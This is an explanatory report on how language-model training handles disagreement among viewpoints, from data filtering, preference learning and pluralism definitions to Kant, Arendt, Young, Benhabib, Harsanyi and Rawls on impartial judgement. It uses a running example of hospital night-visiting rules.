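# Perspective-taking and the representation of diverse viewpoints in AI training

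## What it means for a model to represent a viewpoint

Perspective-taking means working out how a matter looks from someone else's position in life. Psychologists study it in children and adults, and moral philosophers have long demanded it of judges and lawmakers. It became a practical problem for artificial intelligence when developers began training chatbots on human judgements about which answers are good. People disagree about which answers are good, and a training procedure handles that disagreement in some way even if its designers haven't thought about it.

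This report concerns large language models, which are neural networks that generate text by predicting what comes next. Saying that such a model "represents" a viewpoint can mean several things, partly because a viewpoint includes both the opinion a person or group holds and the reasons and interests behind it.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a hospital must choose a rule for visitors at night, and a manager asks a language model for advice. Option A allows overnight visiting in all rooms, B allows it only in single rooms, and C bans it. Of the people the rule affects, 60% rank A over B over C. The other 40% need quiet, and they rank B over C over A. Everyone prefers B to C, but the majority's favourite is the worst outcome for the minority.

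### Three things people call perspective-taking

One way a model can represent a viewpoint is to predict what a person who holds it would say, such as how a patient would answer a manager's question. Tests of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want, mostly measure this kind of prediction. In a typical test, the model is given a story in which a character misses some event, and then has to answer a question about what that character thinks.

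A model can also represent a viewpoint by reasoning from the person's standpoint, starting from their situation and following the considerations that matter there. Researchers often use this approach to get better predictions. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) begins the model's answer for it with an invitation to think as a character, then lets the model continue. *PICTURE* (2026) prompts the model to work out which events a character knows about before it answers.

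Predicting what a person will choose is different from reasoning from her standpoint, though. A model might predict from a patient's ward and age alone that she will choose B, much as an insurer predicts claims, without understanding why. And reasoning from her standpoint can lead to a conclusion she hasn't reached herself. Perhaps the single rooms open onto her corridor, so that B would keep her awake as well. She might accept that once she heard it, or she might say that the model has misunderstood her.

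Representing a viewpoint can also mean giving someone's interests weight in a decision. A competent fraudster predicts his victim's thoughts and reasons from her standpoint, but gives her interests no weight. Conversely, a sedated patient has no opinion about visiting hours, but her interest in sleep still counts. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) argues that a model which cannot reason about other minds might be unable to consider how its decisions affect people with goals of their own. That seems right, but while predicting people's thoughts helps a model weigh their interests, and may be necessary when those interests are not obvious, it does not ensure that the model gives them any weight.

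*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) models the weighing of viewpoints as a jury. A function for each juror scores every possible answer, and a "welfare function" combines the jurors' scores into one score for each answer. Most of the moral argument is about the welfare function, since it can add up everyone's scores or use only the worst-off juror's score.

It also matters who is on the jury, because a model that takes only its user's perspective leaves out most of the people concerned. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a decision or a system's behaviour affects, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, stress that many stakeholders never use the system. Their example is a model that helps doctors take clinical notes, which also affects patients. In the visiting case, the manager types the question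 and the patient who needs sleep never sees the conversation.

### Where a view can get lost in training

Developers build a language model in stages (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text, and the procedure adjusts its numerical weights to reduce its errors. Nobody marks any view as right or wrong. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this objective pushes a model to give answers in roughly the same proportions as they appear in the text, so in a sense pretraining preserves disagreement.

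But this disagreement is among people who write and whose writing survives selection. Most developers draw on the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It leans heavily towards English, and an active minority of users produces most of what is on the web, as Ziems and colleagues report. The views of a patient who has never posted about noisy wards are missing before any filtering. Developers then filter the text for quality, and filters trained to recognise quality from Wikipedia and similar sources tend to keep prose from wealthy, educated, urban places. Filters can also remove political opinion. In the audit reported in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators marked 54 sentences as political viewpoints that ought to stay in the data.

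In the next stage, instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), developers train the model to produce example answers to requests. If the examples lean one way on a contested question, the model soon does too. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular datasets and used another model to classify their answers to 550 value-laden questions as supporting, neutral or opposing. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised a small Llama 3 model's average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, left neutrality on immigration almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. Later training on standard preference data rarely changed these stances, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same side.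 So a model's leaning on hospital visiting may come from a dataset whose compilers never considered that question.

Preference training starts from comparisons. An annotator, someone developers pay or ask to rate outputs, sees two answers to a request and marks the better one. The pool of annotators can be small. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case from 2022, relied on about 40, most of them English-speaking. Comparisons can also misrepresent what annotators want. Suppose an annotator who needs quiet sees an answer recommending A beside one recommending C, and picks C. Her choice is recorded as a vote for banning visitors, which is not what she wants most, and her reasons are not recorded. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes the general point that people cannot select a view that no candidate answer expresses.

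Often no person makes the comparison. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the preference pairs for Olmo 3, a model family with public training data, into 125,000 from a heuristic, 125,000 from a GPT model acting as judge, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing public reward model and collects no new human labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a set of principles and a model applies them to the answers. The people who write the principles or train the judge then decide much of what annotators used to decide.

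A reward model learns from all these comparisons to predict which answer annotators would prefer. It gives each answer a single score, as if one person had made every choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

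A minority view can disappear in preference training even when the annotators are representative. If the hospital's own people, in their true proportions, compare only answers recommending A with answers recommending B, and A wins 60 to 40, then A gets a somewhat higher reward. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains that optimisation multiplies an answer's odds by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so a narrow lead grows towards certainty as the penalty for departing from the starting model weakens. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a survey on income inequality in which 55% of people favour one remedy and a model gives that remedy 99% of the probability.

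Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, while a fixed reference copy limits how far the model moves. It has the same objective as RLHF and carries the same risk. Some recipes add another round in which a rule-based check replaces the reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). That works for arithmetic, but no rule can verify an answer about visiting hours.

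The stage of post-training that removes the most variety from a model's answers seems to depend on the data as much as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The line trained on step-by-step reasoning examples lost 62% of the base model's variety at instruction tuning and 4% at DPO. A sister line trained on broader data lost 38% and then 23%. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Variety is a rough measure of viewpoints, since some of what is lost is error. Still, the reasoning line lost 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes many contested topics, and that loss is harder to explain as the removal of errors.

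### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues proposed three definitions of what it would mean for a model to keep the views it now loses, and many later papers have adopted them.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it responds to a question with all the reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The manager would read the case for A and the case for B. It is less clear whether the response should include C, because the definition doesn't specify what kind of agreement counts. C is nobody's first choice, but 40% would take it over A. Overton pluralism also produces false balance when the range is drawn badly, as its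 inventors acknowledge.

Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a viewpoint it is told to adopt. When asked to speak for the patients who need quiet, it should recommend B, give their reasons, and fall back on C if B is impossible. A change in the answer alone is weak evidence that the model represents their viewpoint, because it may be reacting to the label "patient" with a stereotype.

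A model that favours A when nobody specifies a viewpoint may still argue well for the quiet patients on request, or it may have lost the ability to do so. Dierking and colleagues tested whether one-sided training removes this ability as well as shifting the default. They trained three models towards one side of a value dispute at a time, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested them as training progressed. The favoured side soon dominated the models' default answers. With more training, the models also stopped following instructions to choose the other side's answer, and usually they could no longer recognise which answer that was. A little extra practice at recognition alone raised both recognition and instruction-following from near zero to over 90% in the final Llama 3.1 versions, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. The practice questions resembled the test instructions,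 which may account for part of the recovery, and commercial training has many aims where this experiment had one. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge a model only by its default answers.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Over many conversations, it would recommend A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. Researchers have several measures of how close such a match is. This behavior suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it is an odd way to advise a hospital, since each manager would hear only one recommendation, chosen by chance. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that it suits controlled settings such as customer support, and note that the model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

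### Whose judgements define success

The three definitions specify what a model should do with disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose judgements define success. Those judgements might come from a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as patients over seventy. The 60/40 split describes the people the visiting rule affects. A poll of the general public could easily give a different split, and a model that matched the public would then misdescribe the ward.

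An accurate total can also hide large errors. A model might attribute A to every patient who needs quiet and to only a third of everyone else. Its total for A would be 40% plus 20%, which is exactly right, but it would be entirely wrong about the patients who need quiet. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case in which a model swaps the opinions of two equal groups. They also separate pluralism from personalisation, because a model can learn that this particular manager likes A and still represent the others badly. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both a pluralistic aim and an observed group of people to test it against. None of those 29 tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

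### The answers people have proposed

Immanuel Kant, and later Hannah Arendt, asked people to judge a matter by considering it from the standpoints of others. Adam Smith, John Harsanyi and John Rawls looked for an impartial judge, who in Rawls's version does not know whether she will be the visitor or the patient lying awake. Theorists of voting and welfare would combine everyone's rankings by an explicit rule and accept the result. Some machine-learning researchers would train the model to preserve the 60/40 split instead of resolving it. Others would have it present the case for both A and B in one answer and leave the choice to the manager. Some hold that the hospital or the developer should ask the people concerned.

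## Kant and Arendt on thinking from everyone else's standpoint

The best-known statement of the demand to think from everyone else's standpoint is in Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), a book largely about beauty. Someone who likes the smell of a flower won't be surprised if it gives another person a headache, but someone who calls the flower beautiful expects everybody to agree, although she can't prove it and has only her own pleasure to go on. Kant asked what could entitle her to expect that, and part of his answer describes how one person, thinking alone, can judge for everyone. Hannah Arendt later turned that description into an account of political thinking.

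### The operation in section 40

Kant calls the ability *sensus communis*, Latin for "common sense". He means a sense that people share, not ordinary good sense. It lets a person who is reflecting on something take account of how everyone else would see it, and so compare her judgement with human reason as a whole. This protects her from mistaking the influence of her own circumstances for a feature of the thing itself.

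Suppose a woman is judging a song that was playing on the night she met her husband. She first sets aside whatever belongs to her own position by accident, including her fondness for that evening and anything in the song that merely charms or moves her. Kant wants her to let go even of sensation, as far as she can, and attend to the form of what she hears. She then weighs her judgement against the judgements of others. Kant says these are possible judgements more than actual ones, so she considers what anyone who had also set aside the accidents of their position could think of the song, rather than asking her neighbours.

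On Kant's account, the judge reaches everyone else's standpoint by setting aside what is peculiar to her, without taking up any particular person's view. What remains should hold for all. This only works if people have something in common, and in section 38 Kant argues that they must. Judging depends on imagination and understanding working together, and if the two didn't relate in the same way in everybody, people couldn't communicate even their knowledge. A pleasure that comes purely from that cooperation should therefore be open to anyone. Kant admits that a judge may get a case wrong, for instance by mistaking charm for form, but he thinks such errors don't undermine her right to claim agreement. A sceptic might reply that no amount of actual disagreement could then count against the principle.

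### The three maxims

Kant then adds three maxims: to think for oneself, to think from the standpoint of everyone else, and always to think consistently. He says they don't strictly belong to a theory of taste, but he includes them because they help explain it. So they apply to thinking in general.

The first maxim forbids letting anything other than one's own reason do one's thinking. Kant calls this passivity prejudice, and he regards superstition as the worst case of it. Freedom from prejudice is enlightenment, which he calls easy in theory but slow in practice, because other people are always confidently promising to satisfy our curiosity. The second maxim, which he calls enlarged thinking, requires a person to detach himself from the personal conditions of his judgement and look at it from a universal standpoint, which he can find only by moving to the standpoints of others. This does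 not depend on talent, so someone of small gifts can have a broad mind. Kant thinks the third maxim, consistency, is the hardest, and that people achieve it only by combining the other two until doing so becomes a habit.

Kant doesn't spell out why enlarged thinking depends on thinking for oneself, but the reason is fairly clear. A person who imagines other people's standpoints without having learned to think for herself will simply adopt the last view she imagined, or the most forceful one. In section 32 he calls it heteronomy (rule by another) to let other people's judgements determine one's own.

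Dunn (2019), in *Plurality and the Potential for Agreement*, points out that the dependence also runs in the other direction. A mind that never leaves its own standpoint can't get rid of its private conditions, so it isn't really thinking actively either. Dunn connects this with Kant's description of three kinds of egoist in the *Anthropology* of 1798. The logical egoist sees no use in checking his judgements against other people's, even to find out whether the ringing he hears is only in his ears. The aesthetic egoist is satisfied with his own taste even if others laugh at it, and the moral egoist treats himself as the only end that counts. Kant calls the opposite of egoism "pluralism", a way of thinking in which someone regards himself as one citizen of the world and not as the whole of it.

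### Why Kant would not take a vote

In section 31 Kant denies that a judge who has to consider everyone should go and ask them. He argues that the universal validity of a judgement of taste rests on the autonomy of the person judging, not on "a collection of votes and interrogation of others". He gives the example of a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful and won't let the public or his friends talk him out of it. The poet may change the poem to please them, but only because he wants recognition. Years later, with more practice, he gives up his early opinion of his own accord.

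The poet looks uncomfortably like the aesthetic egoist, but they seem to differ in how they respond to criticism. Kant says that when others disagree with us, we may rightly doubt our judgement and wonder whether we have seen enough poems to judge this one. Their disagreement can't convince us that we were wrong, but it gives us a reason to look at the poem again and judge it for ourselves.

Kant confines this to taste. If a man sees a wood in the distance where everyone else sees a town, their reports are good evidence that he is mistaken. But if he finds a building ugly, a hundred people praising it does not prove to him that it is beautiful. For Kant, moral judgements rest on a law that reason supplies and do not depend on anyone's feeling. He also thinks we cannot require people to share the pleasures of the senses, since nobody can, for example, convey a scent to a man who has no sense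 of smell.

These limits matter for a case like the hospital's rule on night visitors. The rule depends on noise, sleep, pain and loneliness, which are largely things Kant tells a judge of beauty to leave out. Section 31 is therefore not an argument against asking the patients, and anyone who wants to apply enlarged thinking to such a question must first change the method.

### Arendt's change

Arendt (1967), in *Truth and Politics*, credits Kant with discovering the ability to think from everyone else's standpoint, but says he failed to recognise its political and moral importance. She wrote the essay after the controversy over *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book on the trial of a Nazi official, and much of it is about the difference between facts and opinions. Germany's invasion of Belgium in August 1914 is a fact however many people accept it, whereas opinions depend on agreement. She reads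 Jefferson's "We hold these truths to be self-evident" as conceding that equality needs people's consent and doesn't compel it as a theorem would. Facts should still inform opinions. For example, whatever the manager would like to believe, how loud the ward gets at midnight is a matter of fact.

Arendt writes that a person forms a political opinion by "making present to my mind the standpoints of those who are absent". She describes this as "being and thinking in my own identity where actually I am not". It differs from empathy, in which I try to be or to feel like someone else, and from counting how many people hold each view and joining the majority. Its one condition is disinterestedness, meaning that the thinker has put private interests aside. The thinker then considers conflicting standpoints one after another until reaching some impartial generality.

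The hospital manager might do this by considering, in turn, the positions of the patient whose bed is near the corridor, the father of a sick child, and the nurse on the night shift. He works out what he would think of allowing visitors in all rooms if he were in the patient's bed, without trying to feel her exhaustion or adopting her ranking of the options. After doing the same for the others, he makes up his own mind, and he may arrive at a rule that none of them proposed.

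Champlin (2011), in *Representation in Absentia*, compares the process to a film sequence that cuts from one character's view to another's and never shows the scene from outside. He stresses that the thinker doesn't question the people concerned, and that their absence gives her room to create a version of their view. He says she must then judge what opinion all of them would and should share. Arendt asks for less in the essay, where she speaks of opinions as more or less valid and doesn't say that everyone must reach the same one.

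Arendt departs from Kant in allowing these degrees of validity. Kant's judge sets aside what is particular to her own standpoint until she reaches a position that anyone could occupy, whereas Arendt's judge forms a more valid opinion the more positions she has in mind. The validity Arendt seeks is also narrower in reach. Dunn, drawing on the political theorist Jonathan Peter Schwartz, says that she aims at general validity, which people within a community can recognise, rather than universal validity, which would have to hold for every rational being.

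Arendt also discusses the idea in her essay "The Crisis in Culture", where, as Dunn quotes it, judgement rests on a potential agreement with others. In her lectures on Kant's political philosophy, published in 1982, she describes enlarged thinking as training the imagination "to go visiting", and says that critical thinking is possible only where the standpoints of all others are open to inspection. A person who has judged in this way can only "woo" others to agree, because she can't force them.

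### Kant watches a revolution

One of Arendt's examples in the lectures is Kant himself, who followed the French Revolution from a distance. *We feel our freedom* (Zerilli, 2005) explains why Kant was enthusiastic about the revolution as a spectator, even though he said he would have to condemn it as someone who had to act morally. A person in the streets of Paris wants one side to win and sees only the part he is involved in. The spectator has nothing to gain, so he can look at the event from many positions and consider it as a whole. According to Arendt, Kant found hope when he looked at the revolution this way, because it opened new horizons for the future.

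Kant's judgement of the French Revolution is his own. He doesn't reach it by averaging the opinions of royalists and revolutionaries, or by imagining what either of them felt. The judgement also gives nobody permission to start a revolution, and Arendt writes that it "does not tell one how to act".

That remark is awkward for anyone who hopes to use representative thinking to make decisions. Kant could admire the revolution from Königsberg without having to act, but a hospital manager has to set a rule. The example of Kant and the revolution fits Arendt's lectures, where she is interested in the spectator, better than her 1967 essay, where she describes a citizen forming an opinion on an issue. Readers come away with rather different theories depending on which text they emphasise, and the main dispute over her work is partly about this difference.

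### Agreement or freedom

Jürgen Habermas, who holds that norms are valid only if the people affected could accept them in free discussion, made the standard objection to Arendt in 1977. He argued that by denying that political judgements can be true or false, she leaves "a yawning abyss between knowledge and opinion" that no argument can bridge. As Dunn reconstructs the worry, political debate then becomes an exchange of preferences, in which people can list their views but have no rational way to settle which is better.

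In *Em defesa do universalismo* (1994), Seyla Benhabib tries to keep Arendt's idea within a theory of moral conversation. Frateschi (2014), in *Universalismo interativo e mentalidade alargada em Seyla Benhabib*, explains that Benhabib uses it partly to correct what she regards as Habermas's excessive rationalism. Zerilli, quoting Benhabib, describes her as finding in Arendt a "procedure for ascertaining intersubjective agreement", but Benhabib is less demanding in the 1994 text. There, moral conversation aims at what Arendt called anticipated communication, with people with whom one knows one must eventually come to some agreement, rather than at consensus or unanimity.

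Zerilli thinks the argument about agreement focuses on the wrong problem. In her view, Arendt turned to Kant to show how people can affirm human freedom, and although Arendt has an account of validity, it was never her main concern. Zerilli's example is the Declaration of Sentiments, which Elizabeth Cady Stanton and other campaigners issued at Seneca Falls in 1848. It echoed the Declaration of Independence but held that men and women are created equal. Zerilli rejects the common description of this as the logical extension of a principle. She argues that the existing principle had grown up around white men with property, and nothing in it forced anyone to connect equality with relations between the sexes. The campaigners used imagination to make that connection, which changed what others could see as part of their common world. Zerilli acknowledges that this goes beyond Arendt, who thought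 of imagination only as a way to reproduce what is absent.

Dunn accepts much of this but objects that it leaves Habermas's question unanswered. Once a community has heard its many perspectives, it still has to do something with them, and if public speech served only to preserve the space for public speech, it would be hard to say why anyone should take part. He thinks Arendt allows for agreement and refuses only to guarantee or coerce it. He asks us to imagine two people who disagree because neither will listen, and two others who still disagree after each has imagined the world from the other's point of view. On Arendt's view, the second pair's judgements are more valid. Arendt does say outright that considering more standpoints makes an opinion more valid, so she evidently cared which opinions are better, even if she had no test to settle the matter.

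The method's drawback is that it doesn't guarantee what verdict people will reach. Schwartz believes that people who enlarge their thinking will, in practice, come to accept human rights. Dunn doubts this, since a rational sociopath could consider everyone's perspective just because he finds it useful. And since Arendt doesn't count political judgements as true or false, the most she can say of a racist opinion is that it is worse than others, which many people will find too weak.

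### Young's objection

Iris Marion Young (1997), in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity*, argues that we cannot understand other people's experience by imagining ourselves in their place, because life histories and social positions differ too much. She calls the relation between people reciprocal because they owe one another respect, and asymmetrical because their positions aren't interchangeable. As Zerilli presents the argument, Young thinks that the talk of imaginative visits assumes that positions are reversible and so hides the power relations between them. On Young's view, people can take others' perspectives into account because they have heard those others express them, and imagining those perspectives is no substitute.

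Suppose the hospital manager is healthy and sleeps through noise. He imagines himself in the bed near the corridor and hears a few footsteps. He has done what Arendt recommends, because he has imagined being in another position while keeping his own identity. But the woman in the bed is in pain, wakes whenever a door closes, and can't go home. He has imagined her position as if he would still have his own health and his freedom to leave. Because she lives under the rule he writes, she suffers the consequences of his mistake.

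Arendt's refusal of empathy gives her a partial defence, because she never claims that the judge knows what the patient feels. But it also exposes her to the objection, because a judge who keeps his own identity when he imagines other standpoints also keeps his blind spots. Arendt says that an opinion is more valid the better the judge can imagine how he himself would feel and think in someone else's place, which implies that some attempts are worse than others. How often people misjudge one another is a question for experiments, but the patient could complain even if the manager guessed right, because he would have decided for her without hearing her.

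### The replies

Young had raised the point before 1997 in comments on Benhabib's book *Situating the Self*, and Benhabib answers those comments. She begins with the word "symmetry", which Young took to mean that people mirror each other. Benhabib says she meant only that they have equal standing. In her terms, symmetry holds between "generalised others", people with the same moral rights as anyone else. She distinguishes them from "concrete others", individuals with particular histories, needs and limits.

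For Benhabib, reversing perspectives means anticipating, more or less, what another person is likely to do or how she feels about something, not getting inside her head. A teacher, for example, needs some idea of what will puzzle a pupil who is new to the subject. Everyone does this all the time, and Benhabib argues that no social world could exist otherwise. People even tell their own life stories partly in the voices of others who have told those stories differently. She asks why it should be so hard to recognise the other outside us if the other is already inside us.

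Benhabib and Young also drew opposite lessons from the 1991 hearings in which the law professor Anita Hill accused Clarence Thomas, a US Supreme Court nominee, of sexual harassment. According to Benhabib, Young took the episode as a sign that social groups cannot see things from one another's standpoints. Benhabib replies that no group involved had a single standpoint. African-American women disagreed among themselves about Hill, as did African-American men and white feminists. She thinks the hearings showed that women could form a coalition across racial lines. She adds that if people could never reverse perspectives, nobody could learn anything about racism or sexism from those who suffer it.

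This reply refutes the claim that understanding across groups is impossible, but I don't think it shows that solitary imagination is good enough, because in Benhabib's example the teacher's pupils correct her every day.

The manager may not hear for years that he was wrong. Benhabib concedes much of this. She says that an outside observer can never adequately state the standpoint of a concrete other, which has to come from that person's own description of herself. She also agrees, as Young asks, to distinguish between taking another's standpoint, reversing perspectives, and taking others' perspectives into account in a judgement.

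She still defends imagined conversation for occasions when a real one is impossible. People often have to act immediately, and she thinks they should then imagine the conversation with everyone their action will affect. She expects this to happen mostly among family, friends and lovers, but she thinks norms of justice for a whole community are legitimate only if those concerned take part as widely as possible. A hospital's visiting rule matters much less than a constitution, but it also binds strangers, and the manager can talk to most of them by walking down the ward.

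Zerilli objects to the compromise of listening to the people we can reach and imagining the views of the rest. She says it treats imagination as a poor substitute for hearing people, when imagination is valuable for the distance it gives. A judge who looks from several standpoints remains something of an outsider to all of them, including her own, and can notice what people absorbed in the matter miss. This argument is persuasive for a spectator such as Kant, but less so for someone with the power to impose his conclusion, because he is involved in the results.

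La Caze (2008) gives a different kind of reply to Young in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*. Young describes the proper attitude to others in terms of wonder, an openness to what is unfamiliar in them, and of the gift, which differs from an exchange of equivalents. La Caze finds problems with both, and uses friendship and political representation to argue that self-respect complicates Young's account. The hospital example suggests how it might, since the patient who needs quiet also has to consider the visitors, and if she treats their need as too foreign to question, she may give up her own sleep. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency* likewise concludes that recognising someone as a full moral agent takes both symmetry and asymmetry.

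### What a judge has to do

A judge who accepts all this must first establish the facts, since imagined standpoints can't replace them. She then has to decide whose standpoints to consider, and neither Kant nor Arendt gives her a rule for that. Kant doesn't need one, because his judge reaches everyone's standpoint by setting aside what is peculiar to her own. Arendt says that considering more standpoints is better, but nobody can consider them all. The people who come to mind first are likely to resemble the judge, so she has to look for others who don't. Given Young's objection, she also has to listen to those who can speak, and let what they say correct what she had imagined.

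She must then judge for herself. The manager can't defend his rule by saying that 60% wanted it, or that the patient by the corridor asked for it, although both may be good reasons to reconsider it. According to Arendt's lectures, which Dunn quotes, the manager instead owes people an account of how he came to his opinion and for what reasons. They can respond to it, and he may have to change his mind.

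Some of those affected by a decision can't speak for themselves. Benhabib discusses animals and trees, which can't take part in any conversation about how people should treat them. She says that only one of us can try to get the others to notice something on their behalf, and that the others can dispute it. A patient sedated overnight is in the same position until morning. Somebody has to imagine being that patient, and a nurse who knows the ward should be able to say when that person has imagined it wrongly.

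## Smith, Harsanyi and Rawls on impartial judgement

Kant and Arendt expect a judge to put her private interests aside, consider many standpoints, and then make up her own mind, but they give her little help with the first step. Adam Smith, John Harsanyi and John Rawls treated that step as the main problem. They thought a judgement becomes fair when the person making it removes the influence of her own position in the world, and each described a way to do this. Harsanyi and Rawls also claimed that anyone who does it will arrive at a definite rule for settling conflicts of interest, but they disagreed about which rule.

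### The impartial spectator and the ideal observer

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed all of China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, and sleeps soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he wouldn't sleep at all. Yet the idea of saving the finger by sacrificing all those people would horrify him. Smith's explanation is that people learn to look at their own conduct as an impartial spectator would, since he thinks benevolence is too weak to overcome such lopsided feelings. A man who examines what he has done divides himself into two people, one who acts and one who watches. The watcher understands the situation but has no stake in it, and sees the man as only one person among many.

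The spectator judges by imagining himself in someone's situation and noticing what he would feel there, which may differ from what that person feels. Smith says that we pity a man who has lost his reason even if he is laughing. The spectator can also feel less than the person does, so an angry man who wants approval has to lower his anger to a level the spectator can share.

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth used a figure like this to define moral rightness. Roughly, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including how each person's life feels from the inside. She is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Smith was describing how people come to judge themselves, whereas Firth was analysing what people mean when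 they make a moral claim, so Firth's theory doesn't require such an observer to exist.

Richard Brandt soon objected that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently, as normal people do. The definition would also be little help to the manager who has to set the visiting rule. An ideal observer would know how much sleep each patient would lose and how lonely each would be, but Firth doesn't say how she should weigh lost sleep against loneliness.

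### Harsanyi's equal chance

Harsanyi, an economist, replaced the observer's reaction with a calculation. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) restates an argument he first published in the 1950s. He distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones. If a man prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official under socialism, he is making a judgement about his own interests. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his position in either.

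Harsanyi makes this precise with two assumptions. The chooser has the same chance of being each person in society, from the best off to the worst off. He also maximises expected utility, which means that he multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. If society has n members and a policy gives them utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, the policy is worth this much to him:

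(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

The right-hand side is society's average utility. Anyone who accepts the assumptions must therefore rank policies by their average utility, which is a form of utilitarianism.

Suppose three patients share a ward. Policy X allows visitors all night. It gives the two patients who want company a utility of 10 each, and the third, who can't sleep, a utility of 1. Policy Y limits visiting and gives each patient a utility of 6. Harsanyi's chooser has a one-in-three chance of being each patient, so he chooses X, which has an expected utility of (10 + 10 + 1)/3 = 7, over Y, which has an expected utility of 6.

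These numbers must measure how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it. If they were incomes, the answer could change, because an extra pound usually matters less to someone who already has many. For example, if utility were the square root of income, X would average about 2.44 and Y about 2.45, so the same chooser would prefer the equal division. An average utilitarian can therefore favour fairly equal incomes.

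Harsanyi measures utility by the gambles people accept. If a woman pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he infers that the $1,000 has at least a thousand times as much utility for her as the $5. Rawls objected that this measures her attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the gamble reveals only how much she cares about the prize. It may reveal more than that, since two people could care equally about $1,000 but differ in how much they mind losing a bet.

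Harsanyi also has to compare one person's utility with another's. His chooser imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Anyone judging whether a menu full of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory has to go by whether they like fish. Harsanyi's approach goes further than Arendt's and answers part of Young's complaint, because the manager would have to imagine lying by the corridor with the patient's pain and light sleep.

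Harsanyi thinks the manager could do this in principle because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone. If he had the body and life history of the woman by the corridor, he would have her preferences. But Harsanyi admits that people know too little about those laws, and about one another, to avoid errors in practice. The manager could follow the formula perfectly and still reach the wrong answer because he put 5 where she would have put 1.

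### Rawls's veil and the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people who have to agree on the principles that will govern the basic institutions of their society. In this "original position", they know general facts about economics and psychology, but a veil of ignorance hides their class, race, sex, talents and religion. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, the veil also hides their psychological dispositions, so nobody knows whether she is cautious or likes to gamble. Rawls argues that whatever they agree on is fair, because no one can tailor a principle to suit herself.

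Rawls thinks people behind the veil of ignorance would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, which people may not trade for economic gains. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they come with positions that are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This last condition is the difference principle. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Rawls applied it only to what he called primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which people want whatever else they want.

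The rule behind the difference principle is maximin, which ranks each option by its worst outcome. Someone who uses it on the ward compares the 1 in X with the 6 in Y and chooses Y. Rawls agreed that maximin would be a strange way to make most decisions, but he thought the original position was unusual. The people in it have no evidence about how likely they are to end up in any particular position. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that his principles guarantee. Other principles might leave them in a position that nobody could accept, such as serfdom justified by its benefits to everyone else. Their agreement is also final, so they shouldn't promise something they may be unable to live with. A patient who had agreed to X might find on her third night without sleep that she can't keep her word.

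Rawls also objected to averaging itself. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the one who suffers the pain also enjoys the health. He argued that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person, and so ignore the separateness of persons. When the hospital moves from Y to X, two patients gain 4 each and the third loses 5. The total rises by 3, but nobody experiences the total, and the third patient gets nothing in return for her lost sleep. Harsanyi's chooser treats the three patients as three possible futures of his own, so a one-in-three risk of a bad night may be worth taking. But the patients haven't taken that risk together, and the third bears the whole loss.

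### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi tested maximin on an ordinary decision. Someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which she can take only if she flies out the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires her to stay, however small the chance of a crash and however much she wants the Chicago job. Harsanyi says that a person who always followed this rule could never cross a street.

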